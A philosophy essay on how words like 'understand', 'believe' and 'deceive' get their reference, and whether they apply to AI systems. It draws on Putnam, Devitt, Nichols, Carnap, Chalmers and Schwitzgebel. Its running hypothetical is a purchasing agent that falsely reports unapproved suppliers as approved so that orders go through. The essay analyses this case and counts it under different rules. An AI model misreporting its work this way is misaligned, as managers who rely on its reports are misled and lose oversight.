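Under this convention, "cat" refers to whatever kind of thing the cats around here are. If we discovered that they had always been robots, we could keep the word, and cats would be robots. But if they are animals, as they appear to be, a robot that looks and purrs like one is not a cat.

If "understand" works in the same way, the earlier point about animal brains becomes an argument against the purchasing agent:

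1. "Understand" refers to whatever condition the samples share.
2. The samples are human beings.
3. The condition they share is a biological one.
4. No program is in that condition, so no program understands anything.

A liberal about error can accept all of this. Better performance by the agent wouldn't change her mind, since XYZ would not become water by quenching thirst better. The analogy between whales and AI fails in this respect because AI agents were not among the samples of "understand", while whales were among the samples of "whale" from the beginning, and the discovery was about them.

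The argument depends on step 3, which the causal-historical account does not supply. According to Martí's *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, new things count as members of a kind because they resemble the samples, and the relevant resemblance may be in hidden structure, appearance or function.

Putnam agreed that if the liquids we call "water" had only their surface features in common, those features would have decided what counts as water. He also allowed that people may sometimes call XYZ "water" if they are using it as water. By the same reasoning, if what matters about understanding is what it enables people to do, the agent might count as understanding.

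This flexibility makes it harder to defend Putnam's verdict that XYZ, the water-like substance on Twin Earth, isn't water. McDowell argues in *Externalism without Essentialism* that once Putnam gives up Kripke's commitment to essences, he can no longer support that verdict, because he no longer has a sufficiently general notion of being the same substance. Someone who relies on function to apply words like "understands" to machines can't also treat it as obvious that XYZ isn't water.

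Ordinary speakers' judgments don't settle the matter either. Martí discusses experiments by Devitt and Brian Porter on words for biological kinds. When participants had to choose between a statement that fitted the causal-historical account and one that fitted a descriptive account, they split almost equally. When they saw only one of the statements, most accepted it, whichever it was. A later experiment described a chef who serves a synthetic seed with the look, taste and nutritional content of rice but completely different genes. Most answers fitted the causal-historical account, but a substantial minority did not.

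Martí thinks such experiments record first reactions to stories in which nothing is at stake. She asks whether you would order the new "rice" for a friend with severe allergies who can safely eat rice. She wouldn't, because two things that have behaved alike so far may behave differently in new conditions if they differ underneath, and calling both "rice" doesn't protect the friend. The same caution makes sense for an agent that has applied the purchasing rule correctly a thousand times. Before trusting it with an unfamiliar contract, the company has reason to ask whether whatever produced those results will work there too, and it can ask this without deciding whether the agent understands.

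### Which of its kinds a sample stands for

Step 3 also runs into the qua problem. A tiger is a mammal and an animal, so pointing at one and saying "tiger" doesn't determine whether the word applies to tigers, all mammals or all animals. Even "whale" has this difficulty. English speakers apply it to sperm whales and blue whales but usually not to dolphins, although sperm whales are more closely related to dolphins than to blue whales.

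One reply is that every individual has a place in a single hierarchy of natural kinds, and that the first speakers to use a term intend a particular level of it. For "tiger", this would be the level above the Sumatran tiger and below the genus *Panthera*. Iikawa and Sasaki object that scientists don't classify things in a single hierarchy. Newtonian fluids, for instance, belong to hierarchies in both physics and chemistry.

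Devitt and Kim Sterelny instead add a little description to the baptism, so that the speaker means "this animal" or "this liquid". That works well for tigers, but for understanding, the speaker might mean "this ability", "this mental state" or "this state of the brain", and each choice gives a different answer about the agent. Nobody had a reason to choose before machines could hold a conversation.

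Raatikainen prefers a proposal by Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, who add *foils*, things the word does not apply to. Speakers notice that certain features go together in the samples and guess that one underlying property helps cause them all. The word refers to that property if there is one. If the guess is wrong, the word may refer to nothing, or speakers may have to reconsider what it is for.

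Under this proposal, the samples for "understand" might be pupils who can apply a rule to new cases, explain it in their own words and notice when someone breaks it. Good foils would be pupils who have only learned the rule by heart. Both groups have human brains, so having one can't be what separates the samples from the foils, which rules out the crudest version of step 3. But the difference might still be a process that occurs only in brains, or a way of organising information that a program could share. Studying pupils alone can't show which matters, because in pupils the two have always occurred together.

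It may therefore be indeterminate whether the word applies to the agent. The philosopher Hartry Field held something similar about Newton's word "mass". Physicists now distinguish relativistic mass, which varies with speed, from proper mass, which doesn't. Field thought that Newton had partially referred to both, and that this didn't stop Newton from talking about the world successfully. In the same way, "understand" might partially refer to both a biological process and a way of organising information. The auditor and the engineer would then each be right under a different way of making the word more precise. Raatikainen accepts that, as science advances, there may be room to negotiate and stipulate which way to adopt, and he doesn't think this refutes the causal-historical account.

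To avoid the indeterminacy, Iikawa and Sasaki propose that relevant later theorists determine what earlier speakers referred to. If so, the auditor or the engineer may already be right, but neither can find out from the logs, because the answer depends on research that nobody has done yet.

### Belief on the evidence of ordinary practice

A liberal can also start from the way people already talk about language models. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use *inflationism* for the view that at least some attributions of mental states to these models are right, and *deflationism* for its denial. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. After exchanging letters with a pen-pal for a lifetime, you would be sure that the pen-pal had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to change your view merely because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine.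 They conclude that we should ascribe mental states to such a system unless we find a good reason not to.

Grzankowski and colleagues then examine two general reasons people give. One is that models succeed at a task and then fail at a slightly different version of it, like a pupil who has memorised the answers. They reply that a failure can have other causes. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may have received the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", not as separate letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

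We can't tell which failures count against an AI system having beliefs until we know which features of human belief are essential. People usually feel uncomfortable when they come across evidence against something they believe. If this discomfort is part of what belief is, an agent that calmly corrects its records may have no beliefs.

The other reason given for denying that models have beliefs is that they only predict the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this rules out belief only if a model's output can't be explained by both prediction and belief, and a person's actions have both a neural and a psychological explanation. Finishing the sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is…" involves predicting the next word, but it can also involve reasoning. They add that any output is consistent with next-token prediction, so the objection can't be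 used to work out which tasks a model will fail.

These replies remove some obstacles to saying that a model has beliefs, but they don't show that it has any. To argue that it does, Grzankowski and colleagues rely on *modest inflationism*, which treats everyday usage as evidence about what mental words mean, but evidence that science can overturn. They give the example of the word "plant". Biologists decided that kelp is not a plant, but everyday usage still helped to show which natural kind the word fits best. The group of all green plants fits better than either of the two narrower groups within it, which would leave out too many things that people call plants. Likewise, if people readily say that chatbots believe things, we should look for a kind of state that chatbots and people could share.

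This is an answer to the qua problem, since everyday usage selects the level at which to look for a kind. But the evidence then includes the disputed cases. When people ask whether an agent has beliefs, they disagree about whether "belief" already covers such systems, and the engineer is as much an ordinary speaker as the auditor. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that everyday attributions can be mistaken, as when a very simple chatbot such as ELIZA briefly fools someone. They don't say how much disagreement would stop usage from favouring the liberal side.

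The weight they give to usage also depends on the mental state. They argue that belief and desire can be understood in undemanding terms. On an account they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the effects we ordinarily expect of beliefs. They call such a state an *F-belief*. The purchasing agent's record that the supplier is unapproved might be an F-belief if it represents the supplier's status and affects the agent's behavior in the right way.

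Grzankowski and colleagues are much more cautious about consciousness. To be conscious is to have experiences, such as feeling pain, and many theorists think this requires a highly integrated mind, with emotional sensitivity and some self-awareness. Models' reports of experiences are poor evidence, because their training text contains many such reports by people, and that is plausibly enough to explain why models produce them. So someone could follow Grzankowski and colleagues in saying that the agent believes the supplier is unapproved, and still refuse to say that it feels uneasy about the false report.

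They claim that a system which satisfies Fodor's account of belief has a real mental state of a lean kind, and that we may call this state a belief as long as we make clear that we mean it in the undemanding sense. They don't claim that the account is correct for human belief. They recognize that their claim could become trivial, with "the agent has F-beliefs" meaning only that the agent meets the conditions for F-belief. They answer that these conditions pick out a real kind and are not an arbitrary list. The engineer could accept that too, and still say that English speakers use "belief" to mean something richer.

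If Devitt is right that a word gets its reference from many occasions of its use, then each time people seriously say that a chatbot in front of them believes something, they add to those occasions. With enough of them, "belief" could come to apply to chatbots, just as "Madagascar" came to apply to the island. The engineer would then be misusing the word, although nobody would have learned anything new about chatbots.

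## Choosing the convention by its purpose

Shaun Nichols thinks that two people can disagree about whether free will exists and both be right. He starts from surveys that Caruso summarises. Participants read about a universe where earlier events determine everything, and most said that nobody there would have free will. Nichols takes these results to show that people ordinarily think free will involves choices that nothing determines in advance. He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that nobody makes such choices, which would make the everyday idea of free will badly wrong.

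Philosophers draw different conclusions from an error like this. Galen Strawson says that free will doesn't exist, while Manuel Vargas says that it exists but isn't what we thought. According to Nichols, Strawson is using a restrictive descriptive convention, and he is right that nothing fits the description. Vargas must be using a more liberal convention, because under Strawson's he would be saying something he himself thinks false. His convention might be causal-historical, so that "free will" refers to whatever people exercise in the paradigm cases, perhaps an ability to act on reasons. Nichols concludes that both are right.

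The *discretionary view* holds that there is more than one convention for fixing what a word like "free will" refers to, and that we may choose between them according to our practical interests. Nichols, quoted by McCormick, writes that "there need be no mistake in adopting one convention or the other". He admits that nobody knows how much practical interests influenced which words people kept in the past.

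On this view, the auditor could truly say that the purchasing agent deceived the manager, and the engineer could truly say that it didn't. But they can both be right only if both conventions are available in English. If English speakers already follow one of them, anyone who uses the other is either misusing "deceive" or giving it a new meaning, even if the new meaning is useful.

### What people say about catoblepas, water and salmon

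*Ambiguous Reference*, by Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, tested whether people can use both conventions. Participants were told about the catoblepas, an animal that medieval writers described as having a deadly gaze. Nothing fits the description, but it apparently began with sightings of wildebeest. The paper reports finding both the descriptive reading, on which there were never any catoblepas, and the causal-historical reading, on which catoblepas were wildebeest. Some participants seemed to contradict themselves, which the paper explains as a switch from one meaning to the other.

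Michael Devitt and Brian Porter expected a better test to favour the causal-historical account. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, they gave 80 people a revised version of the story and asked what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. They discarded 27 answers as unclear, including "They were actually wildebeasts so there is no such thing as Catoblepas." Of the rest, 30 treated catoblepas as real animals and 23 said or implied that none had ever existed.

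When other people each judged a single ready-made statement, 34 of 38 accepted that catoblepas were real but falsely described, and 33 of 40 accepted that they did not really exist. Average confidence in both groups was above 8 out of 10. When another 62 people judged both statements, one after the other, 31 gave contradictory answers.

Devitt and Porter don't think these results show that the word has two meanings, although the discretionary view might seem to predict them. An ambiguous word, such as "bank", has two regular uses, and people who know the word are aware of both. The participants who contradicted themselves showed no sign of having noticed two meanings. They had also first seen the word "catoblepas" a minute or so earlier, so it had no established meaning in their language. Devitt and Porter count this as a fault in their own experiment.

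The catoblepas story raises the retention question, but experiments on new cases are more relevant to a machine that may or may not deceive. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, used the Twin Earth liquid, which isn't H₂O, along with similar stories about gold and tigers. According to the draft they presented at a conference, they recruited 600 people, of whom 391 passed two comprehension checks. Among those who read about the liquid, 21% said it was water and 25% said it wasn't. The other 54% said there is a sense in which it is water, but also a sense in which it is "not truly water at all". When the liquid didn't look like water either, 81% said it wasn't water.

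Tobia and his co-authors also varied the purpose of the classification. Of 456 participants, some read that a university science department had to supply its students with water for a practical test, and others read that a town prohibited residents from making pools of water without approval. Other versions again used gold and tigers, and one group read about no rule. People who read about the town's rule were more willing to say that the new sample belonged to the familiar kind.

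Another experiment replaced Twin Earth with salmon that a laboratory had genetically modified to grow all year round. Both 150 people online and 193 graduate students, most of them at elite universities, were more willing to call the fish salmon when it was for sale at a farmers' market than when it was for use in a laboratory.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the discretionary view, because only the purpose changed, not the fish. But the purpose accounted for only about 4 to 7% of the variation in people's ratings. The wording of the "two senses" answer may also partly explain its popularity. In a 2009 experiment that Devitt and Porter describe, participants could answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and only 17% did. Tobia's version told participants that there were two senses and suggested how they differed.

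In *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), Haukioja, Toorman and two colleagues tested the ambiguity claim by asking 600 participants three types of question about samples like the Twin Earth liquid. The answers did not confirm that words like "water" have two meanings, and were consistent with deep structure alone deciding what counts as water. *Fake gnus!* (2021) goes further and denies that the earlier experiments supported ambiguity. It also cites Kripke's test that if a word has two meanings, we should expect some other languages to use two words. It would be surprising to find a language with one word for whatever looks and tastes like water and another for H₂O, each as ordinary as "water" is in English.

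The experiments give little evidence that a single convention governs every word for a kind. But they don't establish that speakers have two conventions to choose between, and participants' answers depend heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. Devitt and Porter's explanation is that different words work differently. Biologists use "echidna" for animals with a certain evolutionary history or inner nature, because they want to explain things about them. "Predator" probably applies to whatever preys on other animals. For "water" and "salmon", which matter to cooks as well as scientists, both kinds of factor may count, and whether the word applies may be indeterminate when they conflict.

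If so, practical interests do influence reference, but they are the interests of a whole community over a long period. An auditor can't change what "deceive" means to suit her immediate purpose. She has more freedom where existing use leaves a case open, because she isn't overruling a settled convention. None of these experiments tested whether existing use leaves the case of the purchasing agent open.

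### Drawing conclusions from a theory of reference

Mallon, Machery, Nichols and colleagues object to using a theory of reference to draw conclusions about what exists, as in "nothing fits the description of free will, so there is no free will". They think people's intuitions about cases like Gödel's differ too much to assume that one theory is correct for every speaker.

Devitt replies that intuitions about reference were the wrong evidence, and that we should look at how people use words. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, did this for names. They told participants a story like the one about Gödel, in which the ancient Chinese astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih had not done what people credit him with, and asked them to judge a statement that would be true if the name worked descriptively. About 95% of the answers went against the descriptive account, as did 81% for another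 name, "Ambiorix". Devitt's reply is good for names but weaker for kind terms, because the people who wrote about catoblepas in their own words were using the term, and they still split 30 to 23.

Another reply is that people who hold the discretionary view don't have to assume that one theory is correct. They accept the variation and ask which convention to adopt. But they do assume that several conventions are available, which is itself a claim about reference, and the evidence for it is the mixed results above. A more cautious version of the view would leave reference out and concern only which usage would serve people best.

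### Whose interests count

Caruso agrees with Nichols that reference is ambiguous but still thinks Vargas is wrong. He argues that "free will" fails to refer on either convention. It fails on the descriptive convention because nothing fits the description. On the causal-historical convention, whether the term refers depends on what people first applied it to. People can't point at free will the way they could point at a whale, and Caruso thinks they first applied the term to the experience of acting freely.

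To support this, he asks us to imagine people who respond to reasons as we do but never feel that they are acting freely. Their actions would seem to them to come from somewhere else, like the movements of a Ouija board. They would probably not have introduced the term "free will". Caruso also considers whether the term could have been attached to practices of praise and blame, but these vary too much. In some cultures, a family may avenge a killing by killing the killer's relative, who had no control over the crime. So he settles on the experience of acting freely, in which our choices seem undetermined. If no choice is undetermined, the term was attached to something that never happens.

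McCormick answers that Caruso has relied on a description without saying so. If the term refers to whatever the first samples had in common, people's beliefs about them shouldn't matter, and the samples may well have shared something real, such as acting on reasons. She adds that even if the first attempt to attach the term failed, later speakers could have attached it to something similar. Her first point is persuasive against the causal-historical convention as she and Caruso describe it. It is less persuasive if, as Devitt and Sterelny suggest, the first use of a term includes some description, because Caruso can then ask what that description was.

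The rest of McCormick's reply is about interests. She imagines a woman called Anne in a sixteenth-century community that burns witches. Anne's friend says that witches don't exist. A scholar who wants to learn about medicinal plants uses "witch" for women with traditional knowledge of healing, and says that witches exist and Anne is one. On Nichols's view both statements could be true, but the scholar's could get Anne killed. McCormick thinks saving Anne clearly matters more than learning about plants, so everyone there should use the restrictive convention, and the scholar can call Anne a healer instead.

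With free will, by contrast, McCormick thinks the more important interest favors the liberal convention. In her example, an autocrat called Vlad is on trial for war crimes. Yulia, whose only child died in an airstrike, tells the tribunal that he acted freely and is to blame. His lawyers reply that nobody has the kind of free will that would make him deserve punishment. The tribunal can't simply find that both are right. McCormick thinks it should side with Yulia, because refusing to hold Vlad responsible would add to the wrong done to his victims. She concludes that the liberal convention should apply to "free will" generally.

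Vlad's case shows that a body with one decision to make needs one convention, at least for that decision, but not that everybody else has to use the same one. The tribunal could find that Vlad acted freely, in the sense its rules require, while Strawson went on telling his students that free will doesn't exist. McCormick's ranking of the interests is also open to dispute, as she expects. Caruso would say that the lawyers' client has a strong interest in not suffering harm he doesn't deserve, and that a state can protect people from Vlad by detaining him, much as it might quarantine someone with a dangerous disease. McCormick asks him how anyone could explain that to Yulia.

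### Whether whale oil was fish oil

In 1818, a New York court had to choose a convention in a case about three casks of oil, which is the subject of the historian D. Graham Burnett's book *Trying Leviathan*. The state had recently begun to require that fish oil be inspected, partly because leather-makers complained that dealers were selling them adulterated oil. Samuel Judd had bought whale oil without having it inspected, and an inspector named James Maurice sued him for the penalty. Judd argued that whale oil isn't fish oil.

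The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that a whale is no more a fish than a human being is. The jury also heard that oil merchants dealt in "fish oil" and "whale oil" as separate goods. But most people still called whales fish. Devitt and Porter think it fairly clear that ordinary English allowed this throughout the nineteenth century, and they cite the philosopher John Dupré, who argues that "fish" isn't really a scientific term. The jury found for Maurice after about fifteen minutes.

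Each of these conventions served a purpose. Mitchill wanted to group animals by anatomy, which explains a good deal about them. A merchant wanted to know what was in the cask, so that an order for whale oil wasn't filled with cod-liver oil. The jury followed common usage, which has an advantage for a law that ordinary people must obey. But if this law was meant to protect buyers of oil from cod and similar fish, the merchants' usage would have served it better than the jury's or Mitchill's. The legislature seems to have agreed, since it soon changed the law to exclude whale oil.

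The verdict cost Judd money, but it didn't require Mitchill to reclassify whales or merchants to relabel their casks. They could all keep their own conventions because they seldom read one another's documents. The law caused trouble because inspectors, merchants and jurors all had to interpret the same phrase in it.

### One log and three readers

Suppose three people study the purchasing agent's logs after it has worked for a year. Each could reasonably adopt a different rule for applying the word "deceived". The auditor has to find orders that went through on false information. A judge is hearing the company's claim that the agent's supplier is liable for deception. An interpretability researcher, who studies how a model's internal computations produce its output, wants to find what produces the false reports.

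- The auditor counts every report that contradicts the agent's own records, because each of those orders needs checking whatever caused the mistake.
- The researcher counts a false report only if the agent would have told the truth where the truth didn't block the order. Otherwise she would be mixing deception with boilerplate, which probably has a different mechanism.
- The judge also requires this, as the nearest thing to an intention, and requires in addition that someone relied on the report. (This is a simplified rule for an invented court. Real ones differ.)

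Say there were 100 reports that contradicted the records. The table shows how many count as deception under each rule.

| What happened | Reports | Auditor | Researcher | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent always writes "approved", and the manager relied on it | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent writes "approved" only where the truth would block the order, and the manager relied on it | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
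| The same, but the manager noticed and cancelled the order | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 30 | 20 |

As long as the three work separately, their differences cause no problems. The discretionary view explains well why none of them is mistaken, provided that ordinary usage does not settle the agent's case.

Suppose the auditor writes in her report, "The agent deceived its managers 100 times." The researcher uses the 100 logs as examples to train a program to detect deception, but 70% of them are boilerplate. The company's lawyer reads the sentence out in court, where it overstates the number fivefold by the judge's rule. Conversely, if the auditor reads the researcher's finding of 30 deceptive reports and rechecks only those orders, she leaves 70 orders based on false information unchecked.

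A careful reader could ask who wrote the sentence and interpret it accordingly, as Nichols interprets Strawson and Vargas. But people often meet such a sentence second-hand, with no indication of its purpose. In the experiments with salmon and water, the purpose changed people's judgements only slightly even when the story stated it outright. The auditor could write "deceived, for audit purposes", but anyone summarising her report would probably drop the qualification first.

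McCormick's approach would be to ask whose interest matters most and have everyone use that person's convention. If the risk of a wrong judgment against the supplier matters most, everyone would use the judge's rule. The auditor could then call the 80 reports that rule leaves out "false reports", just as the scholar can call Anne a healer. This approach works well when the people who give up the word have a good substitute.

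Choosing the convention by its purpose works less well when the parties disagree about the ranking. The firm that supplied the agent also has a practical interest in the strictest convention for "deceptive", because it could then advertise that its agent never deceives anyone. The discretionary view allows this, since it lets practical interests decide without specifying whose. One reasonable restriction is to count only the purposes of the people who will rely on the sentence. Buyers who read the advertisement want to know whether they can trust the agent's reports, and the strictest convention would mislead them about that.

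The restriction doesn't help with the auditor's sentence, because three people with different purposes will rely on it. She would do better to leave the word out and write that 100 reports contradicted the agent's records, that in 30 of these the agent wrote "approved" only because the truth would have blocked the order, and that managers relied on 20 of those 30. All three readers could use that information. The word would be harder to avoid if the company's contract with the supplier promised that the agent would not "deceive" its users. The judge would then have to decide what "deceive" meant in the contract, as the jury had to decide what "fish oil" meant.

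## Settling the matter by explicit definition

The company and its supplier could have made the judge's job easier by defining "deceive" in their contract. Lawyers and scientists often define words this way, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought philosophers should too. His method, which he called *explication*, replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose.

### Carnap's four criteria

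Explication begins with some informal tidying up, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, explains. One gives examples of the uses that need sharpening and sets the rest aside. When the logician Alfred Tarski defined "true", he was concerned with true sentences and not with true friends. Then one proposes a replacement, which should do reasonably well on four criteria:

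- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are more precise.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws, or connects with theories that already work.
- Simplicity: if several candidates do equally well otherwise, the simplest wins.

All four criteria are matters of degree, and an explication can sacrifice some similarity to better meet the others. Carnap's example was the decision to stop classifying whales as fish, which went against common usage but suited biologists. He also discussed the replacement of "warmer" by "temperature". *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) checks this replacement against the four criteria. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers provide exact rules for applying the concept, temperature appears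 in the ideal gas law, and both the rules and the law are simple.

A definition can also show that people have been using one word for two things. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and in 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several harmless-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap separated two concepts. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence E. Then

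E absolutely confirms H if P(H | E) > t, where t is a threshold such as 0.9

E incrementally confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H)

Suppose a positive blood test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 15%. The test confirms incrementally that she has it, but not absolutely, because 15% is still low. Some of Hempel's assumptions hold for absolute confirmation and others for incremental confirmation, and his absurd result depends on mixing the two. On Carnap's view, definitions are only better or worse for a given purpose, and a word can have several, so neither concept is the correct meaning of "confirm".

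The interpretability researcher's rule for the purchasing agent could be turned into a definition of this type:

An agent's report is deceptive if (1) it contradicts a record that the agent made or read during the task, and (2) the agent reports truthfully in at least 8 of 10 reruns in which the truth would not block the task.

The definition is fairly simple and more exact than the everyday word "deceptive", though the figure of 8 out of 10 is arbitrary. It does less well on similarity to the everyday word, because it misses deception by true statements, such as reporting that a supplier passed its last inspection but leaving out that its approval has since lapsed. Whether it is fruitful depends on experiments. If agents that meet it on purchase orders usually also meet it on expense claims, researchers could predict one from the other. Otherwise, the definition groups many unrelated reports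 under one heading.

### Whether a definition changes the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart.

Pinder thinks people usually make this objection sound cruder than it was, and explains it with an example. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there seems to be no reason to side with either of them, so apparently the plate is neither warm nor cold. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that one of them has misjudged it. But we still don't know where the argument about warmth went wrong, or why it seemed sound. Strawson allowed that a new concept very close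 to the old one could help with such a puzzle, but he thought the help would come mostly from explaining how the two concepts are related.

Carnap replied to Strawson by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many things. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. But as Patrick Maher pointed out, her problem was never about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's was about ordinary language. Carnap also argued that many traditional problems exist only because ordinary language is confused, so we lose nothing when a better language eliminates them.

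Maher's own, more modest defence is that we can define an exact concept, prove something about it, and then see whether a parallel argument works for the vague one. Pinder accepts that this can teach us something about the vague concept, but notes that it requires keeping both concepts, whereas Strawson objected to replacing the vague one with the exact one.

A company that wants to know which orders to recheck is in the bacteriologist's position, and can adopt the two-part rule without worrying about Strawson's objection. If the engineer wonders whether a program can deceive anyone at all, the rule won't settle that, but it may still help in the way Maher describes. If the agent meets both conditions and the engineer still won't say it deceived the manager, the engineer must think something else is missing, and the others can ask what it is.

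### Banning the word to see what remains

David Chalmers's test for verbal disputes is a methodical way of asking. He sets it out in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), and it has three steps:

1. Ban the word that may be causing the trouble.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree, and which expresses part of what they were arguing about.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was about more than the word. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

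Agreeing on what "planet" means will normally settle a disagreement about whether Pluto is one, but agreeing on what "killed" means won't settle whether Oswald killed Kennedy. Two research groups called the same mismatch "agentic upward deception" and "agent completion unfaithfulness". As with Pluto, they would have little left to argue about without those names, since both wrote down the same inequality.

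Suppose the three observers must discuss the purchasing log without the word "deceive", and also without "lie" and "trick", which would bring back the same argument. They might then respond as follows.

| Statement | Auditor | Engineer | Head of purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes listed the supplier as unapproved, and its report listed it as approved | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| The agent would have reported the true status if this had made no difference to the order | Agrees | Disagrees | Not sure |
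| The agent wanted the order to go through | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |

The disagreement about the middle statement is factual, and a rerun could settle it. The last statement contains "wanted", whose meaning is also in dispute, so that word has to be removed too. If the auditor meant only that the agent adjusts its steps to get the order through (want₁), and the head of purchasing meant only that the agent feels no urge to get it through (want₂), they were arguing about words.

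But the auditor may think that the agent could feel an urge. Then they disagree about whether the agent is conscious, and it is unclear what simpler words they could use to restate the disagreement. Chalmers thinks some concepts are so basic that there are no simpler words for restating disputes about them. In such cases, failing to find a restatement doesn't show that a dispute is verbal.

The test also doesn't make the word unimportant. Chalmers distinguishes disputes in which nothing depends on usage from those in which what a word should cover is a serious practical question. If the contract entitles the company to a refund whenever the agent "deceives" a user, the parties could agree on every restated sentence and still not know whether the company is owed a refund.

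### Putnam's robots

Several years before he worked out his account of "water", Hilary Putnam argued that whether robots are conscious calls for a decision rather than a discovery (Putnam, 1964). *Robots* imagines a community of robots that speak English and do science but know nothing about how they are built. When one of them sees something red, a switch inside it, flip-flop 72, turns on, and it says that the thing looks red. Centuries later, the robots discover the switch. Some robot philosophers announce that seeing red is simply having flip-flop 72 on. Others object that a robot can know that something looks red without having heard of flip-flops. The robots now face the mind-body problem for the same reasons that humans do.

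The philosopher Kurt Baier had objected that a person reports a sensation because she knows she is having it, while a robot's internal state merely causes it to make the report. Putnam answered that a robot could have internal states related to one another, and to its behaviour, in all the ways a psychological theory of human beings requires. Such a robot would have a "sensation" and would "know" that it had one. He used quotation marks because he thought he had shown only that talk about robots is analogous to talk about people. Whether the robot's "knowing" is really knowing depends on whether the robot is conscious, which, he wrote, "is what we have to decide".

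He had two reasons for calling it a decision. Arguments based on how psychological words work give the same result for the robots as for us, so they can't show that robots lack minds. But the rules of our language also don't require us to count a robot as conscious just because it has the same psychology as we do. He concluded that the claim that such robots are conscious is neither true nor false until we decide whether to treat them as members of our linguistic community. He preferred to include them, because excluding someone for having hard body parts seemed to him as silly as excluding people for the colour of their skin.

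Putnam's claim is about robots whose psychology matches ours throughout. The purchasing agent's psychology is nothing like ours, and observers who decided now whether it deceives people would be doing so before running the obvious tests. The claim also faces a difficulty about consciousness, since many people think that a robot either feels pain or doesn't, whatever we decide to say, and that a community that decided wrongly would have made a terrible mistake. The claim is easier to accept for "deceive". Once everyone agrees on what the agent recorded, what it would have written in other circumstances, how its reports come about and whether it feels anything, it is hard to say what would be left to discover.

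### Redefining "belief" or coining a new word

Someone defining a term can give an old word a new definition or coin a new word. Schwitzgebel makes an argument that bears on this choice in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason in certain ways. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous won't wear them, recoils when she sees them, and thinks a little less of a friend who wears them. Her brain, or whatever else underlies these dispositions, matters only because it produces them.

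Schwitzgebel's argument asks us to try out a language that does distinguish between people by what goes on underneath:

1. Some people have all the dispositions that go with belief, conscious experiences included, but their minds have a very different internal architecture. We call their state "schmelief".
2. Your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan schmelieves it.
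3. You'll want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, so you invent "lululief".
4. "Lululief" turns out to be the more useful word. It tells you what not to buy either of them for their birthday, and you can use it of people you have just met, whose architecture you don't know.
5. Everyone therefore ends up using "lululief", and that is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along.

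The argument is persuasive about what we usually care about, but step 5 goes too far. English has the word "sibling" for what brothers and sisters have in common, but people still mostly say "brother" and "sister". Schwitzgebel also helps the argument by stipulating that Jordan has the same dispositions as Trina. With a real stranger or AI agent, we have seen only some of the behaviour, so Martí's caution about the synthetic rice applies.

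Nor does the argument show that AI systems believe things, because Jordan has conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel thinks that something without any would at best be a borderline believer, and that people won't agree any time soon about which AI systems are conscious. For the meantime he proposes *belief\**, which requires the right dispositions to behave and reason but leaves out consciousness. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if, roughly:

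- it usually answers "Paris" or something equivalent when asked
- it often relies on the fact when answering related questions
- it rarely denies the fact or claims not to know it
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from this and its other beliefs\*
- it goes on doing all this unless it meets evidence to the contrary

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered "iron", then counted along the row and concluded that the element was cobalt. He decided that it probably had no belief\* on the matter, though he thought that models of the time were consistent enough about Paris to have one there.

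These conditions cause trouble when applied to deception. Suppose the purchasing agent wrote "unapproved" in its notes but tells everyone who asks that the supplier is approved. It then fails the first and third conditions, so it doesn't seem to believe\* that the supplier is unapproved. If deceiving someone requires saying what one disbelieves, then the more consistently an agent gives false answers, the less it counts as deceptive. Human liars don't pose the same problem because, on Schwitzgebel's account, a person's dispositions hold only if nothing interferes, and a wish to mislead interferes. He says further conditions could be added to his list, and it would need another one to handle deception by AI systems.

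He also admits that the asterisk probably won't last. If someone moves the pills and a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left them yesterday, its colleagues will say it thinks the pills are there. Saying "thinks-asterisk" is a nuisance, even for people who are sure the robot isn't conscious. In time people will forget the asterisk, "belief" will come to mean what "belief\*" means now, and asking whether robots *really* believe things will sound like a philosopher's quibble. Schwitzgebel finds this forgivable, but adds that people will still care about consciousness and will need another word to keep track of it.

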